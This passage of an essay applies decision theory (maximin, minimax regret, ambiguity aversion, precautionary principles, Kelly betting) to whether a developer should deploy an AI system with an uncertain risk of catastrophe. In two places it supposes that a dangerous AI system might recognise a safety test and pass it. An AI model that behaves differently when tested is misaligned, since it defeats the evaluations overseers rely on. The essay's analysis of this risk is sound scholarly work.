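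A defender of maximin can answer that airlines' safety records give a good estimate of the chance of a crash, so Rawls's conditions for using the rule aren't met. That answer fails for obscure threats with no such record, such as a claim that a new kind of phone mast might end the world by an unknown mechanism. Gardiner would exclude this threat as unrealistic, but Sunstein points out that doing so involves a judgement about probability.

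That judgement can be rough, since a person can be confident that a threat is negligible without giving it a number. The problem is that a threat judged just realistic enough determines the decision completely, while one just short of that has no influence. One possible fix is to weight each case by how seriously the decision maker takes it, but Dominitz and Manski found that a weighted maximin rule works badly. Another is to mix the worst case with the best.

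Other economists objected that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein rejects this because it assumes that people know the probabilities. He accepts a version of the objection when they know a range of probabilities. For example, a regulator who knows that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05% shouldn't spend without limit to eliminate that risk.

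*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for focusing on the worst case. People may lack precise probabilities and choose to assume unfavourable ones, or they may give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. Harsanyi's traveller is a problem mostly for people with the second reason. People who are cautious because they don't know the probabilities can become less cautious as the evidence improves. If a developer's tests lower the top of her range from 15% to 8%, she should proceed even under Γ-maximin.

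### When holding off could also end in extinction

Bostrom argues that people have to choose between risky futures, because giving up superintelligence leaves humanity exposed to other existential risks, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies emerge. If nuclear war or an engineered disease might kill everybody while the developer waits, the worst case is extinction whatever she does, so maximin gives her no reason to prefer either option.

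The same thing happens when a society faces several hazards at once. Removing one of ten equally catastrophic hazards does not change the worst case. Sunstein's own worry is that a society that tried to eliminate every catastrophic hazard of unknown probability might have no money left for hazards that are terrible but not catastrophic and have a 90% chance of occurring.

Γ-maximin avoids the tie by comparing probabilities of extinction. Suppose that proceeding carries a total risk of up to 15%, and that holding off carries a risk of up to 5% from other causes. The worst expected value of holding off is 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, slightly more than the 0.85 for proceeding. If the risk from other causes could be as high as 6%, the value of holding off falls to 0.846 and the developer should proceed. Her decision now depends on whether the upper bound on that risk is 5% or 6%. The other causes include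 wars and diseases as well as AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate their combined risk that precisely.

Minimax regret doesn't produce a tie even for a developer who has no range. Her maximum regret from proceeding is 0.9, which occurs if she deploys a dangerous system when nothing else would have gone wrong. Her maximum regret from holding off is 1, which occurs if she shelves a safe system that would have prevented some other extinction. In the simple example with total ignorance, adding this second possibility changes her choice from holding off to proceeding. But that possibility is remote, because it requires both that another disaster strikes and that the shelved system would have stopped it. Harsanyi's complaint about remote possibilities therefore applies to minimax regret too.

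### An option that nobody chooses

Under minimax regret, a person's choice between two options can depend on a third option that she rejects. When the risk ranges from 0% to 15%, the developer proceeds. A third option might be to spend her budget on defences against dangerous AI, which are worth 0.97 if the risk is 15%, but only 0.8 if there is no risk.

| | Value if risk is 0% | Value if risk is 15% | Largest regret without defences | Largest regret with defences |
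|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Hold off | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Build defences | 0.8 | 0.97 | – | 0.2 |

She doesn't build the defences, because they have the largest regret of the three options. But being able to build them improves the best result available when the risk is 15%, so the regret from proceeding rises to 0.12 and she now holds off. An option she rejects has changed her choice between the other two. Maximin doesn't have this problem, because an option's worst case doesn't depend on what else is available.

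Dominitz and Manski's general approach suggests a reply. They want decision theory to help people do well in the choices they actually face, and they don't value consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake. If the risk was high, a developer with three options really could have done better by building defences, and her regret reflects that.

This is a fair answer for one person with a fixed list of options, but it is less convincing for a public decision about AI, where companies, campaigners and governments all propose options. Someone who wants a ban could add an expensive defensive programme to the list without expecting anyone to choose it, and someone who wants to go ahead could add an option that does extremely well if AI is safe. A regulator would need to settle which options are realistic before using minimax regret, and people who disagree about AI are likely to disagree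 about that too.

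## Ambiguity aversion as a middle course

If the risk of catastrophe could be anywhere from 0% to 15%, a developer can act on the average of 7.5% and proceed, or act on the 15% and hold off. She could also consider the whole range but give extra weight to the higher probabilities. That would make her *ambiguity averse*, meaning that she prefers options with known probabilities to comparable options with unknown ones. Many people have this preference in ordinary gambles, and economists have argued for decades about whether it is a mistake.

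### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, imagined two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One has exactly 50 of each colour. The other could have any number of red balls from 0 to 100. A person bets on a colour, draws a ball, and wins $100 if it is that colour. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with the known mixture.

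No single probability fits those choices. Someone who prefers to bet on red from the known urn must think that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. If she also prefers the known urn when betting on black, she must think that black has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn too. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%.

Ellsberg's other example uses one urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Each bet in the table pays $100 if the ball drawn is one of the colours listed for that bet.

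| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People very often prefer betting on red to betting on black, which implies that they think red is more likely. The same people often prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". Yellow counts equally in both bets, so this implies that they think black is more likely than red.

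The choices violate Savage's *sure-thing principle*, a consistency condition under which a choice between two options shouldn't depend on outcomes where both pay the same. Maximin and minimax regret, applied to the payoffs alone, don't explain the choices either. Every bet pays $100 at best and nothing at worst, so maximin ranks them equally. Adding the same prize on yellow to two bets doesn't change how much less either could pay than the other, so minimax regret gives no reason to switch between them.

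Ellsberg collected these answers informally, without a controlled experiment. Some people, including the economist Paul Samuelson, kept to Savage's conditions. Others violated them, thought again and stood by their choices, as did Savage himself when Ellsberg last tested him. Ellsberg admits he had been reluctant to test him again.

### How strong the preference is

Many later experiments found the same preference, but its size depends on how the experimenter asks. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky reported in 1995 that people who priced both bets would pay about $24 to draw from an urn with a known mix of colors and about $15 for one with an unknown mix. When separate groups each priced only one bet, both offered about $18. Fox and Tversky concluded that people mind ambiguity mostly when a comparison reminds them how little they know.

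In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve looked for the known odds at which people became indifferent between a risky bet and an ambiguous one. They found ambiguity aversion "only as a secondary phenomenon", so the preference is real but less dependable than Ellsberg's examples suggest. Fox and Tversky found a large effect when people compared the options directly, as the developer does, since holding off is always an alternative to proceeding. But someone who thinks the effect comes from how people see the options has a reason to discount it.

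More information doesn't always remove ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg found that people still avoided the unknown urn, though somewhat less, after two red and two black balls had been drawn from it. He thought ambiguity depends on the amount, type, reliability and consistency of the evidence. By that standard the risk from AI is highly ambiguous, because experts who have seen much of the same evidence give estimates from near zero to 99%.

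### Three models of the developer's choice

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out what a person's choices must be like if she always judges an option by the lowest expected value in her range. Economists call this rule *maxmin expected utility*, and it is the same calculation as Γ-maximin. It fits the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn, because a bet on red has a 1/3 chance of winning while a bet on black might have none. Likewise, a bet on black or yellow has a 2/3 chance, while a bet on red or yellow might have only 1/3. The developer again holds off, because the expected value of proceeding might be only 0.85.

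In *α-maxmin* (alpha-maxmin), she takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected values. If a is the weight on the worst case:

value of proceeding = a × 0.85 + (1 − a) × 1 = 1 − 0.15a

This equals 0.9 when a is two thirds, so she holds off only if she puts a weight above 0.9 on the worst case. The common choices in Ellsberg's problem require only a weight above one half. Someone with a weight of 0.6 would therefore choose like most of the people Ellsberg asked and still deploy the system.

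In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) tried to separate what a person believes from how much she dislikes not knowing. Maxmin represents both with a single range of probabilities. If one developer uses a range of 0% to 15% and another uses 0% to 8%, an observer can't tell whether the first knows less or is more cautious.

In their model, the developer calculates the expected value of proceeding at each probability she takes seriously. She then puts those values through a curve that rises more and more slowly, so that a value below the average counts against proceeding by more than an equal distance above it counts in favour. Finally, she averages the results according to how likely she thinks each probability is. Suppose she thinks 0% and 15% are equally likely and uses an exponential curve, which represents constant ambiguity aversion.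 If k measures the strength of the aversion:

certainty equivalent = −(1/k) × ln(½e^(−k) + ½e^(−0.85k))

The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed value that she would find exactly as good as proceeding.

| Aversion coefficient k | Certainty equivalent of proceeding | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no aversion) | 0.925 | Proceed |
| 1 | 0.922 | Proceed |
| 9 | 0.901 | Proceed |
| 10 | 0.899 | Hold off |
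| 50 | 0.864 | Hold off |

She switches at about 9.6. As k grows without limit, the certainty equivalent approaches 0.85, which is why Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

A coefficient of 10 is a very strong aversion, so with this range of risks a mild dislike of ambiguity makes no difference to the developer's decision. With that coefficient, if she had to stake everything on Ellsberg's unknown urn, with one colour bringing complete success and the other catastrophe, and thought every mixture equally likely, she would value the gamble no more than a known 23% chance of success, although its average chance is 50%. Mild aversion matters more when the average risk is already close to the threshold. If she thought the risk was equally likely to be 0% or 19%, a coefficient of about 1.1 would be enough to make her hold off.

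Under the smooth model, evidence about which probabilities in the range are more likely can also change the decision. If the developer comes to think 0% is three times as likely as 15%, then even at a coefficient of 10 the certainty equivalent rises to 0.937 and she proceeds. Under maxmin she would still hold off, because 15% remains possible. But the smooth model requires her to say how likely each probability is, which may be no easier for someone who couldn't put a number on the risk.

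### Whether the preference is rational

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd. Their examples include avoiding information and letting sunk costs affect a decision.

A small change to Ellsberg's 90-ball urn shows how such problems arise. A woman who uses maxmin has bet on black or yellow. Somebody draws a ball, tells her it isn't yellow, and lets her switch to red or yellow. The chance that the ball is red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance that it is black is between 0 and 2/3, so she switches. If the ball had been yellow, either bet would have won. She could therefore have predicted, when she chose her original bet, that she would never prefer it once she learned whether the ball was yellow.

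She could stick to her plan instead. But then her choice between betting on red and black would depend on a prize on yellow that she can no longer win, which looks a lot like basing a decision on a sunk cost.

Refusing free information is a more serious problem for anyone who wants developers to test their systems. Suppose a developer knows that a system has a 7% risk of causing catastrophe. The system is equally likely to pass or fail a free test, but she can't tell which result would indicate a higher risk, because a dangerous system might recognise the test and pass. After a pass, the risk could be anything from 0% to 14%. After a fail, it would be 14% minus that figure, because the two must average 7%.

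Without the test she should proceed, which is worth 0.93. If she takes the test and uses maxmin, she will hold off whether the result is a pass or a fail, because either way the risk might be 14%. Holding off is worth 0.9, so before taking the test she should be willing to give up as much as 0.03 to avoid it. Someone who maximises expected value and has no view about which result is worse still puts the risk at 7% after the test, so she proceeds and loses nothing by having taken it.

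One reply is that the developer can commit in advance to ignoring the result, which works if she can trust herself to stick to it. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider offered another in 2003. They showed that people who use maxmin don't reverse their plans if their original range allows for every combination of risks they might face later. Here, the developer would have to treat the risk as anywhere from 0% to 14% before taking the test. She would then be consistent, but only because she had discarded her knowledge that the overall risk is 7%, and she would hold off from the start.

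*Foundations of ambiguity and economic modeling*, a reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, argues that many of their main points don't apply to quite a few of the newer models. This is partly right in the testing example, where milder ambiguity aversion makes avoiding the test rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the developer uses the smooth model and thinks the pass is equally likely to mean a risk of 0% or 14%. With a coefficient of 10, proceeding is worth about 0.907 after either result, so she still deploys and has no reason to avoid the test. With a coefficient of 15, proceeding is worth about 0.899, and she again has a reason to avoid it.

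The same reply says that Ellsberg's urns are a poor setting for understanding why sensible people might want to take account of ambiguity. This seems fair, since a person choosing between urns loses little by treating unknown odds as even, while someone deciding on a new technology may have good reason to distrust every figure she has. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that the standard theory doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one. That is a real gap, but a developer who distrusts her estimate could also revise it without changing how she makes decisions.

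Defenders of expected value add that much apparent ambiguity aversion has other causes. People who suspect that an experimenter has filled the unknown urn to make them lose should avoid it on expected value alone. Ellsberg himself expected people to wonder whether someone had rigged the urn.

They also worry that ambiguity-averse people turn down good bets. Suppose a café owner thinks the chance of rain is between 35% and 65%. One bet pays her £12 if it rains and costs her £10 if it stays dry, and another pays £12 if it stays dry and costs £10 if it rains. At the least favourable probability in her range, each bet loses her £2.30 on average, so under maxmin she refuses both. Together, the bets guarantee her £2, and she can collect it if she considers them as a pair, but opportunities often come one at a time.

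Ellsberg noticed a similar way round his own puzzle. If people can toss a coin to choose their colour, as they could in some of the economist Howard Raiffa's experiments with students, they have exactly a 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever mix of colours it holds. Neither remedy helps the developer much, because no second bet pays out if her system causes extinction, and tossing a coin to decide whether to deploy would halve the risk but leave it just as unknown.

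I do not think any of these arguments shows that ambiguity aversion is always irrational.

Together, these results show that ambiguity aversion has drawbacks, one of which can be that a developer is less willing to test. The case for waiting to learn more doesn't depend on ambiguity aversion, and it may even become weaker when a developer dislikes ambiguity enough.

### Ambiguity about holding off

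In the simple example, only proceeding is ambiguous, so ambiguity aversion can only favour holding off. But fixing the value of holding off at 0.9 was a simplification.

Suppose holding off is equally likely to be worth 0.8 or 1. Its average is still 0.9, but a developer with a coefficient of 10 now values it at only 0.857. Proceeding is still worth 0.899 to her, so she proceeds. Her dislike of ambiguity previously made her hold off, but it now favors proceeding because holding off has become the more ambiguous option.

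### Safety measures that may not work

A similar reversal can happen when people choose between reducing a risk and doing something else worthwhile. Suppose a government can fund either an AI safety programme or hospitals, and the hospitals bring a guaranteed benefit of 0.02. The table shows the value of each choice in two situations.

| Situation | Fund the programme | Fund the hospitals |
|---|---|---|
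| The risk is between 0% and 10%, and the programme would remove all of it | 1 | 0.92 to 1.02 |
| The risk is 10%, and the programme would remove anything from none to all of it | 0.9 to 1 | 0.92 |

At the midpoint of each range, the programme is better by 0.03 in both situations. But a government that puts more than 80% of the weight on the worst case funds the programme when the doubt is about whether it is needed, and funds the hospitals when the doubt is about whether it works. Real safety research involves both kinds of doubt. Someone who is fairly sure that AI is dangerous, but doubts that anyone knows how to make it safe, is closer to the situation in the bottom row, where ambiguity aversion counts against the research.

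### Paying for prevention

Ambiguity aversion may also discourage prevention in a less obvious way. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2013), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, distinguish measures that make a loss smaller, such as fire sprinklers, from measures that make it less likely, such as safer wiring. They conclude that ambiguity aversion always increases spending on the sprinklers but may reduce spending on the wiring.

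In their model, an ambiguity-averse homeowner acts as if a fire were more likely than her average estimate, which makes sprinklers more attractive. But if new wiring lowers the chance of fire by one percentage point whatever that chance was, its benefit stays the same. The payment, however, hurts more, because she pays for the wiring even if the house burns down, and she will miss the money more if she has just lost half her wealth.

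Suppose she has £100,000, could lose £50,000 of it in a fire, and has logarithmic utility. If the chance of fire is 30%, she would pay about £533 to lower it by one percentage point. If ambiguity aversion makes her act as if the chance were 50%, she would pay only about £462 for the same reduction.

The result depends on how the measure works and on the loss being survivable. Alary and colleagues mention a 2011 paper by Arthur Snow in which ambiguity aversion instead increases spending, because the measure removes the same proportion of the risk in every scenario. If the loss is extinction, nobody will be around to miss the money, so greater pessimism makes prevention seem cheaper, which reverses the effect.

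The timing of prevention matters too. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (Berger, 2014) gives the example of someone who exercises when young to avoid a heart attack in old age. She makes the effort before she knows whether she will have one, so it doesn't burden her when she is already worse off. In this case, ambiguity aversion increases what she would pay for a fixed reduction in the risk if her aversion weakens as her prospects improve, but makes no difference if her aversion is constant.

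Developers mostly pay for safety before deployment, so Berger's timing probably fits them better. The next table applies the exponential curve to three kinds of safety measure, with the two levels of risk equally likely in each row.

| Effect of the measure | Risk before | Risk after | Gain in expected value | Gain with a coefficient of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes one percentage point | 1% or 16% | 0% or 15% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
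| Halves the risk | 0% or 15% | 0% or 7.5% | 0.038 | 0.056 |
| Works only if the risk is low | 5% or 15% | 0% or 15% | 0.025 | 0.011 |

An ambiguity-averse developer values the measure that halves the risk at more than its expected value, because it reduces risk most in the worst scenario. She values the measure in the bottom row at less than half its expected value. Some tests of AI systems may belong in that row. A test that finds obvious faults but fails to catch a model that recognises it is being tested reduces risk mainly in scenarios where the risk was already lower, and leaves the risk in the worst scenario unchanged.

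## Whether the same reasoning would stop every new technology

Maximin, ambiguity aversion and the case for waiting to learn more are not specific to AI. Somebody could have used any of them against the railway or the contraceptive pill, whose long-run effects were also hard to foresee. Critics conclude that anyone who accepts this reasoning about AI has to accept it about every new technology, which they consider absurd.

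Critics usually aim this objection at the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before it has been proved. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to treat a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, goes further by calling for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment and putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

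The Rio version requires very little. Turner and Hartzell's *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (2004) points out that someone who takes no precautions still complies with it, as long as she doesn't give scientific uncertainty as her excuse. Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) describes the "dilemma objection". Critics say that weak versions of the principle are trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and that strong versions rule out the precautions they recommend.

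### Arguments that precaution rules out everything

The philosopher Neil Manson (2002) divided precautionary principles into three parts: a kind of damage, a standard of evidence and a remedy. If the damage is a catastrophe and the standard is mere possibility, he called the result the "catastrophe principle". This principle would have stopped the printing press, since a printed book might one day teach somebody to make a plague that kills everyone. It would also have ruled out a ban on printing, since a doctor might one day need a press to spread a cure for such a plague.

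Turner and Hartzell explain that Manson's argument resembles a standard reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal thought people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only to protect themselves.

Sunstein's argument is harder to answer because it uses ordinary risks. A regulator who demands more tests of a new drug protects patients from side effects, but other patients may die waiting for it. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, concludes that the strong principle is "literally paralyzing", because it forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between. His book *Laws of Fear* (2005) develops the argument and explains that people rarely notice the problem because they tend to focus on one danger, such as the side effects, and overlook the opposing one, such as the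 harm from delay.

Peterson (2006) claims to prove in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that no version of the principle can reasonably apply to decisions that may have fatal outcomes. His proof uses likelihoods without numbers, but numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose a developer has two plans.

| | Catastrophe (worth 0) | Partial success (worth 0.8) | Full success (worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
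| Plan A | 5% | 0% | 95% |
| Plan B | 3% | 10% | 87% |

Both plans have an expected value of 0.95. Peterson assumes that such ties exist, so that some reduction in the chance of catastrophe exactly makes up for a shift from full to partial success. He calls this the Archimedean condition. He also assumes that any supporter of precaution would prefer the plan with the clearly smaller chance of catastrophe, as long as the catastrophes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely. The developer would then have to rank plan B both level with plan A and above it, which is impossible. (The full theorem also assumes that she can rank all her options consistently, and that she never prefers an option that is no better whatever happens.)

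Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the theorem's logic but rejects its assumptions. The theorem requires a complete list of outcomes, but many supporters of precaution care most about cases where nobody has one. He also argues that the Archimedean condition contradicts the idea behind the principle that no ordinary benefit makes up for a fatal outcome.

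He also objects that Peterson's definition of precaution compares only the single most likely fatal outcome of each option. Suppose a team is repairing a nuclear plant where at most one device will explode. Under the first plan, the team will die if any of four devices explodes, each of which has a 6% chance of exploding. Under the second, the team will die if one particular device explodes, which has a 10% chance. Peterson's definition favours the first plan because 6% is less than 10%, although the team's total risk under that plan is 24%.

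Peterson (2017) maintained his conclusion in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. Boyer-Kassem's objections seem to block the theorem, but if the developer rejects the Archimedean condition, they would have to choose a plan with a 3% chance of catastrophe over one with a 5% chance, even if all the safer plan's other outcomes were miserable. Few people are that cautious, so most supporters of the precautionary principle still need to say how much benefit can justify how much risk.

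Cowen makes the historical version of the objection, mostly by implication. He imagines somebody warning the first users of fire that everything will burn and that people could kill with it. He says printing helped bring about religious wars and spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, but he thinks anyone replaying history would still take it "in a heartbeat".

These are examples of technologies that turned out well. The list could not include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel's book compares many cases in which too little precaution did severe harm with relatively few in which too much precaution delayed something useful. That comparison may also be biased, because it is easier to identify people killed by asbestos than people who died because nobody developed the medicine they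 needed.

### Ignoring improbable threats

An obvious remedy is to ignore threats below some minimum probability, such as 0.1%. This answers Manson's objection, because the stories about plagues and printing presses are far less probable than that, but it doesn't answer Sunstein's. Steel points out that the probability of harm from a precaution can also exceed the minimum, and the principle would then support both taking the precaution and rejecting it.

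A fixed minimum probability also gives the wrong answer when the loss is large enough. Suppose physicists put the chance that an experiment would kill everybody at 0.05%. Under a minimum of 0.1%, they could go ahead, although the expected number of deaths among people alive today is about four million. Hardly anyone who proposes a minimum would accept that.

The philosopher David Resnik recommends reasonable measures against threats that are "plausible and serious". He counts a threat as plausible if scientific arguments support it, even if it is improbable. A regulator can therefore act without estimating the threat's probability. But Turner and Hartzell describe a problem for any standard of evidence. If the standard is low, almost everything counts as a threat, and if it is high, the precautionary principle no longer applies to the scientifically uncertain cases it was meant for.

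Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* avoids the fixed minimum by arguing that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This is sensible and follows directly from expected harm. Price applies the rule to whether people should take a risk seriously, which demands much less than banning whatever causes it. For example, a ship's captain who hears about icebergs can slow down and post a lookout without turning back.

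Price also suggests using the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy humanity. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, that rate is roughly one in ten million. This is an extremely strict limit on what developers may do. If superintelligence would prevent most deaths, as assumed earlier, a year's delay is about three quarters of 1% as bad as the death of everyone alive. Removing a risk of one in ten million would then justify a delay of about seven minutes. The limit makes much more sense for someone who counts future generations or expects much less from AI.

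*Pascal's mugging* is the usual name for the worry that a large enough imagined disaster could justify any precaution. In the standard story, an unarmed stranger demands a wallet and threatens to destroy the world by magic if he doesn't get it. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, which means the problem doesn't apply to AI but leaves it unsolved. For other cases, he would rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern. This gives a reason to dismiss the mugger, but it helps less when well-qualified people disagree, as they do about AI.

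### Limiting precaution to worldwide ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, would instead limit the principle to harm that can spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. In such cases, they would require near-certainty about safety before anyone goes ahead. They would leave everything else to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

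Taleb and colleagues have an answer to people who say that they take a risk every time they cross the road. A pedestrian's death does not kill everybody else, and it may make others more careful. They say that progress has come from small experiments whose failures taught people something. Nobody learns from a failure that ends the whole process. Limiting precaution to such failures is therefore principled, because the usual defence of trial and error does not cover them.

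Their mathematical argument is weaker. They treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts for ever, so any chance of ruin outweighs every possible benefit. But if holding off also leaves some chance of extinction, its expected harm is infinite too, and the calculation can't rank the options. They partly avoid this problem by treating some risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. That record is less reassuring than it looks, since nobody could have observed a planet that hadn't survived. Treating some risks as zero also amounts to ignoring risks below a minimum probability, and the restriction to ruin was supposed to make such a minimum unnecessary.

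They also argue that small risks of ruin add up. If a hundred technologies each carry an independent 0.1% risk of ruin, the chance that at least one of them ends in ruin is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

If 100 technologies each carry an independent 1% risk of destroying humanity, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. Approving every such technology because 1% seems small would therefore probably lead to humanity's destruction.

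Repetition makes the policy's total risk easier to see, but the benefits also accumulate, so the policy might still be worthwhile at the lower risk. Suppose each technology makes civilisation 1% more valuable. A hundred of them make it 2.7 times as valuable. With a 0.1% risk each, the expected value is 0.905 × 2.7, or about 2.4 times the starting value. With a 1% risk each, it is about 0.99 times the starting value, which is slightly worse than refusing them all.

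Taleb and colleagues go further and argue that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as inevitable, because the probability of ruin approaches 100% with repeated exposure. That holds if every exposure carries the same risk. If the first exposure carries a 10% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving an endless series is about 81%. Whether AI developers can reduce the risk that quickly is an open question, but releasing models repeatedly doesn't by itself make ruin certain.

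### Good bets that nobody should make with everything

Alexander reached a similar conclusion from gambling theory in his 2023 essay "Kelly Bets on Civilization". He was replying to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had written that he might accept a 2% risk of existential catastrophe for the chance to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Taking that risk 35 times would leave humanity with slightly less than an even chance of survival.

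In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out what share of her money a gambler should stake on each of a long series of favourable bets to make her money grow as fast as possible. Suppose each bet gives her a 60% chance of doubling her stake and a 40% chance of losing it. If she always stakes everything, her expected money grows by 20% a round. But after ten rounds she has a 99.4% chance of having nothing, and all of her expected money comes from the other 0.6%.

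Kelly's gambler maximises the average growth rate instead. If f is the fraction she stakes:

growth per round = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 20%. After a hundred rounds with 60 wins, she has about seven and a half times her starting amount. As f approaches 100%, the last term falls without limit, so she should never stake everything while there is any chance of losing.

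Alexander thinks civilisation should bet heavily on science and technology, because the benefits are usually much larger than the harms, but should never stake everything. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly, some people die in accidents and everyone else becomes much better off. If they try ten that could each kill everybody, with the same odds, humanity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. A person can therefore support nearly every new technology and still oppose one that could kill everybody.

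The usual objection is that a single choice for humanity isn't a series of bets. A gambler who will only ever make one bet gets no benefit from a better growth rate. The economist Paul Samuelson also argued for years that Kelly's rule suits only people whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their money. For such people, losing everything is infinitely bad, so they should refuse any chance of ruin, however small the chance and however large the prize. Applied to extinction, this reasoning would rule out any technology with even a tiny chance of causing it, which is the paralysis Alexander wants to avoid.

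A more modest version of the argument still holds. One reason not to stake everything on a good bet is that losing would rule out all later good bets. This reason applies to humanity even if it faces the choice only once, as long as waiting leaves it other good options, such as narrower AI systems now or the same system after more research. The argument is weaker for someone who agrees with Cowen that the old stability is ending anyway.

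A gambler can also stake a small sum, whereas even a limited release of a system that could cause extinction stakes everything.

### Applying the same rule to the precaution

Steel answers Sunstein more directly, with a two-part principle of proportionality. *Consistency* means the version of the precautionary principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means preferring the less costly of the precautions that meet this condition. He adds that scientific uncertainty shouldn't be a reason for inaction, so nobody may use endless cost comparisons as an excuse for delay.

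Steel rejects two easier answers to Sunstein. The philosopher Per Sandin had suggested that a precaution only has to guard against the danger it targets. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is guarding against infection, and resistant bacteria are a separate matter. Steel sees no good reason to ignore a plausible and significant harm just because the precaution was aimed at a different one. Other writers rely on the idea that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but a government that imposes a regulation is also acting. For AI, that idea could support a developer who declines to deploy her own system, but it counts against a government that forbids everyone else from deploying theirs.

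A rule against risking catastrophe is consistent when applied to carbon taxes, because it supports the tax without also forbidding it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel considers climate change potentially catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severely, but he doesn't consider the tax's estimated cost of 1–3.5% of world output by 2050 a catastrophe.

The reviewer objects that Steel never says what makes something an economic catastrophe, or how to compare one with a health catastrophe. Whether a permanent ban on superintelligence passes the consistency test could depend on the answer. The ban fails if it is a catastrophe for billions of people to die of old age when superintelligence could have saved them. It may pass if those deaths don't count as a catastrophe because people have always died of old age.

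Consistency also ignores how large the two risks are. Suppose the rule is to avoid anything with at least a 1% risk of death. A patient has a 50% chance of dying without an operation and a 2% chance of dying from it. The rule recommends the operation, because the risk of going without it is above 1%, but also recommends against it, because the risk of having it is above 1% too. So the operation fails the consistency test, although any sensible doctor would perform it. Steel can reply that a 5% rule would be better here, since he allows different versions in different settings. But people who can choose the rule case by case may choose whichever one gives the answer they already wanted.

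The reviewer's other worry is that Steel's approach counts the same harm two or three times, because he applies precaution to the science, to the regulators' general approach and to the final decision. Suppose a technology has a 3% risk and the right threshold for rejecting it is 10%. If scientists double their estimate to be safe and regulators halve the threshold for the same reason, the regulators will reject the technology, because 6% is more than 5%.

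### The limits applied to particular technologies

The table applies four limits to seven cases. Most of the entries are judgements about what each limit implies, but Taleb and colleagues give their own answers on vaccination and genetically modified crops.

| Case | Minimum probability of 0.1% | Worldwide ruin only | Consistency and efficiency | Lower bar for larger losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
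| Printing | Go ahead | Go ahead | No ban | Nothing to investigate |
| Vaccination | Go ahead | Go ahead | Trials and monitoring | Ordinary safety checks |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Unclear | Stop | Short pause, then containment | Investigate |
| Genetically modified crops | Go ahead | Stop | Test each crop | Investigate |
| First atomic test in 1945 | Go ahead | Depends on the calculations | Calculate first | Investigate |
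| Large Hadron Collider | Go ahead | Probably go ahead | Safety review | Investigate |
| Frontier AI | Stop, on many experts' estimates | Stop | Depends on the risk | Investigate |

Supporters of these limits can answer Cowen that printing passes every test. Its harms were terrible, but people survived them and could respond, and nobody in 1450 had a plausible account of how a press might end humanity.

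Taleb and colleagues exempt vaccination because they see no risk to the whole system. But the oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can pass from person to person, and in rare cases the virus has regained the ability to paralyse. Health workers have given the vaccine to billions of children. A strict reading of the rule about harms that spread worldwide would seem to cover it, although it has prevented a great deal of paralysis and nobody seriously expects it to cause extinction. Supporters of the rule can exempt the vaccine only by arguing that the probability of ruin is low.

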